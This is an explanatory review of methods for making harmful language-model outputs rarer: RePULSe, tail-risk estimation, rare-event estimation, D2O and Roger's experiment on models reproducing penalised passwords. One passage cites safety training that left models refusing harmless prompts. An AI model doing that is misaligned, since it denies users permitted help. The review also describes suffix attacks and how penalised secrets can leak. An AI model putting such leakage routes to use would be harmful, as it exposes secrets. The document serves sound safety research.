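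About one in 1,250 groups of eight responses to this prompt contains the harmful one. Rejection sampling then discards it, leaving the same kind of training data as if the model had never written it, whereas GRPO would give it a weight of −2.65. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that the probability of an unsampled response can still fall indirectly, when other responses gain probability or when training penalises similar ones. But direct updates against the harmful response become rarer as the model improves.

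Standard safety tests can miss these responses too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. For each request, they compared one response made of the model's most likely tokens with 10,000 randomly sampled responses. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

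| Model | One response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A fine-tuned judge model classified responses as harmful or safe, and with this many samples, even rare mistakes could affect the results. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 at random, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests. The result for Olmo implies an error rate below about one in 50,000 on that model's responses, so judge errors probably explain only part of the increase for the other models.

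### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find bad responses and then penalises the main model for them. The search aims at a distribution ν, which reweights the main model's own responses towards low rewards:

ν(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(−β · r(x, y))

This is the exponential weight from reward-weighted regression with the exponent's sign reversed. A higher β concentrates ν on the worst responses. The factor π(y | x) gives more weight to responses that the main model is still relatively likely to write.

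The main model's loss has two parts:

ordinary loss = −(r(x, y) − b) · log π(y | x), averaged over responses from π

added loss = α · log π(y | x), averaged over responses from ν

The ordinary loss is Reinforce with a baseline b, here the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Minimising the added loss lowers the probability of bad responses, and α sets the strength of this added loss. Values of α between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Larger values lowered the average reward too much, and smaller ones did little to reduce bad responses.

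Sampling from ν exactly would require scoring every possible response, so the second model, q, learns to approximate it. Training minimises a measure of the difference between ν and q that is large when q gives low probability to responses that are likely under ν. This encourages q to cover many kinds of bad response. At each step, q generates several responses to a prompt. Each gets a weight proportional to π · exp(−βr) / q, and the weights add up to 1. RePULSe uses these weighted responses to improve q and to penalise the main model.

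The next table shows the average push on the harmful response's logit in the earlier example, treating each response as a single choice. The values are for β = 2, α = 0.1 and a second model that matches ν perfectly.

| Probability of the harmful response | Its share of ν | Push from ordinary loss | Push from added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.99% | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| 0.01% | 99% | −0.0007 | −0.10 |
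| 0.0001% | 55% | −0.000007 | −0.05 |

Zhao and colleagues show that the added loss has the same effect, on average, as ordinary training with a prompt-specific multiple of exp(−βr) subtracted from each reward. For the one-in-10,000 response, this would mean an extra penalty of about 990 each time the model wrote it. The second model replaces these rare, very large updates with frequent small ones.

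Unlike the penalties for stale failures, which fade, this penalty keeps a total weight of α however rare harmful responses become. This is less dangerous than repeating a fixed set of old failures, because ν changes with the main model and shifts to whichever bad responses are now most likely. If a prompt has no harmful responses left, the penalty falls on the worst of the harmless ones. For ordinary questions, such as how to use a plunger, the second model tended to write nonsense, which is reasonable to penalise.

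Zhao and colleagues first tried a loss that used the average reward of the bad samples as its baseline. This failed badly because nearly all the samples were bad, so those above the average got positive weights and the main model soon learned to write responses that were bad but not the worst. Simply penalising all the bad samples avoids this.

The method also needs a reward that distinguishes degrees of badness. Zhao and colleagues tried replacing the exponential with a cut-off, so that ν contained only responses below a certain reward, but this generally worked less well. If no sample falls below the cut-off, the second model gets no signal to guide it towards low-reward responses.

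### Results on small models

Zhao and colleagues first trained DistilGPT2 on two-token continuations of a single prompt, with a toxicity classifier as the reward model. The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact probability of a list of bad words, mostly swear words. PPO and Reinforce quickly lowered this probability and then levelled off, while RePULSe reduced it much further at almost the same average reward. But without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the main model wrote phrases such as "member member", so similar rewards are weak evidence of similar quality. With a strong penalty, it wrote more natural phrases, and RePULSe still gave a better trade-off than Reinforce with a modified reward.

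The more realistic tests used 20,000 training prompts, some of them intended to elicit harmful responses.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Test responses per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
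| RePULSe's trade-off against the baselines | Better where bad responses are rarest | Better |

Zhao and colleagues plot the trade-off between the probability of a bad response and the average return, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but they don't give exact values. They compare RePULSe with PPO, Reinforce, Reinforce with an extra exponential penalty on low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that searched for bad responses using the main model alone. Every method had the same total number of samples, but RePULSe used half of them for the second model, so it made half as many updates to the main one.

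This budget suited RePULSe because training was nearly complete and extra updates helped the baselines only a little. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training took longer to converge and baselines with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe.

RePULSe also appeared to resist automated attacks better. Each attack added a ten-token suffix to a prompt and counted as successful if any of 1,000 responses was bad. The test covered only ten prompts, so the benefit is uncertain.

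The same reward model guided training and identified bad responses in the tests. If it gave a harmful response a high score, RePULSe would not penalise that response and the tests would not count it as a failure. An independent judge would have made the tests stronger. The second model is also a risk, since developers train it to write harmful text and someone could steal or misuse it.

### Checking how rare a response has become

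Rarity also limits the tests. Zhao and colleagues also measured the average return of the worst 0.01% of responses in the first setting and the worst 0.3% in the second, cut-offs chosen to roughly match their definition of a bad response. If bad responses were about that common, each test found around five in the first setting and 30 in the second. Averaging over ten and five training runs, respectively, helps, but the same tests would provide little information about a failure that occurs once in a million responses.

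Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model responds harmfully with fewer samples by sampling from a less safe version of it. They create this version by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction learned from safe and unsafe examples. To correct for its higher rate of harmful responses, they weight each harmful response by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

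In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's parameters, and they need no examples of the rare event. They replace the yes-or-no definition of the event with a smoother signal that an optimiser can follow, much as RePULSe relies on graded rewards. In their main test, on events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. They used models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters and events whose true probabilities they could verify, such as the appearance of particular tokens. Both methods estimate how likely rare responses are and do not make them rarer, but a developer could use them to check whether a penalty has worked.

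### Learning from human-labelled bad responses

Bad responses can also be collected from people. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) proposed Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), which uses human-labelled bad responses but no human-labelled good ones. They argued that the preferred responses in safety datasets are often harmful too, so imitating them does damage.

D2O replaces the preferred response in DPO with K responses from the model itself:

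L = −log σ( (β/K) Σᵢ log [π(yᵢ | x) / π_ref(yᵢ | x)] − α log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here y_l is the human-labelled bad response and the yᵢ are the model's own responses. With 11 responses and α and β both at 0.1, the bad response starts with a weight of −0.05 and the model's own responses share a total weight of +0.05. Averaging over the model's own responses reduces the effect of any single harmful one.

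Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts from a public safety dataset. Separate reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared each fine-tuned model's responses with the original Alpaca's.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Imitating preferred responses only | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% |
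| Plain penalty on bad responses only | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on the same responses as D2O | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

D2O reduced harmfulness most, but it also lowered helpfulness by 1.31. The plain penalty's scores suggest that it barely changed the model, although Duan and colleagues say it made the model forget useful abilities. Helpfulness fell only slightly, and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed at 38.6%. A low win rate is also consistent with little change, because two nearly identical models mostly tie.

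When sampling the model's own responses for D2O, Duan and colleagues added various instructions to the prompts, including some to behave morally. In an ablation without these instructions, harmfulness fell only from 1.36 to 1.09, a twentieth of the full improvement. Dropping the model's own responses altogether worked better, lowering harmfulness to −0.91.

This is because imitating a policy's own unfiltered samples has no effect on average, like adding a constant to every response's weight. Training on such samples mainly preserves the model's existing behaviour, including its harmful habits. Samples written under moral instructions instead show how the model would respond if told to behave well, and D2O trains it to respond that way without being told. D2O therefore still needs good examples, although people don't have to label them. On another model, Phi-3-mini, adding good responses that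 GPT-4o had checked raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78 and hardly changed harmfulness.

D2O's scores are averages, so they do not show whether it made the rarest harmful responses rarer. D2O is also limited to penalising responses that people have collected. Zhao and colleagues later raised the same concern about DPO-based methods in general, which may not teach a model to avoid bad responses missing from the data.

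*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that plausible but incorrect responses were especially effective as negative examples, so the most blatant failures may not be the most useful to collect. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites GRPO safety training in which models that learned to refuse harmful prompts also refused harmless ones. Neither result directly tests D2O.

### What a model can learn from text it must avoid

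Bad responses from outside the model can contain information that the model did not have, such as a leaked password or an unpatched security flaw. Penalising these responses can be unsafe, even though the penalty is meant to make their text less likely. Roger (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* that a model can generate text that training has only ever penalised.

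Roger trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on invented passwords of 16 tokens, with 26 possible tokens at each position. Each password followed the word "regular" or "reverse". The model had to avoid 2,560 passwords after "regular", and each appeared 60 times.

| Passwords | After "regular" | After "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | Train to produce | No training |
| 95% of the penalised ones | Train to avoid | Train to produce |
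| The other 5%, held out | Train to avoid | No training |

Roger first fine-tuned the model to write random passwords after "regular". He then used DPO with random passwords as the preferred responses and the 2,560 others as the dispreferred ones. Finally, he continued the DPO training while also teaching the model to write most of the dispreferred passwords after "reverse". He tested whether the model would then assign a higher probability to the held-out passwords after "reverse", though they had appeared in training only as dispreferred responses.

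It did, by a small amount. At the peak of the last phase, the typical probability of each correct token was about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the one-in-26 chance level of 3.8%. Over 16 tokens, this makes a whole password about seven times as likely as it would be by chance, but still far too unlikely for anyone to obtain by sampling. The effect was consistent across eight runs and statistically significant. Choosing the peak biases the figure upwards, but random passwords measured in the same way stayed slightly below chance.

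The model can learn this because avoiding a particular password requires information about its tokens. Training on "reverse" taught the model to use that information to produce passwords instead of avoiding them, and the skill carried over to passwords it had never been trained to produce. Someone who can see the model's token probabilities might not need this step, because unusually low values could reveal the penalised tokens.

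Roger designed the setup to make such leakage possible. The leakage required the two prefixes, and the second half of the network had to be frozen during the DPO phase so that the model could recover the information in another context. It occurred only with some Pythia models and only when fewer than 25% of the penalised passwords were held out. Ordinary safety training would seldom reward a model for reproducing most of its penalised text, so the 13% does not estimate the risk in practice. Roger is concerned that some tasks could create a similar incentive, for example if penalised text contained correct code that would help the model elsewhere.

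*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* offers indirect support but does not replicate the experiment. It found that models trained with negative examples were much better at distinguishing correct answers from plausible wrong ones, which suggests that models learn about the content of text they are trained to avoid.

For sensitive text, discarding is therefore safer than penalising, and down-weighting is worst because it trains the model to reproduce the secret. The risk is greatest when the examples come from outside the model, as in D2O. Penalising the model's own samples, as RePULSe does, usually reveals less, because the model could already write them. But a model can also generate a secret by chance during training, and repeated penalties could then cause it to memorise the secret. A developer who needs the example to teach the model not to leak passwords can replace the real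 password with an invented one.
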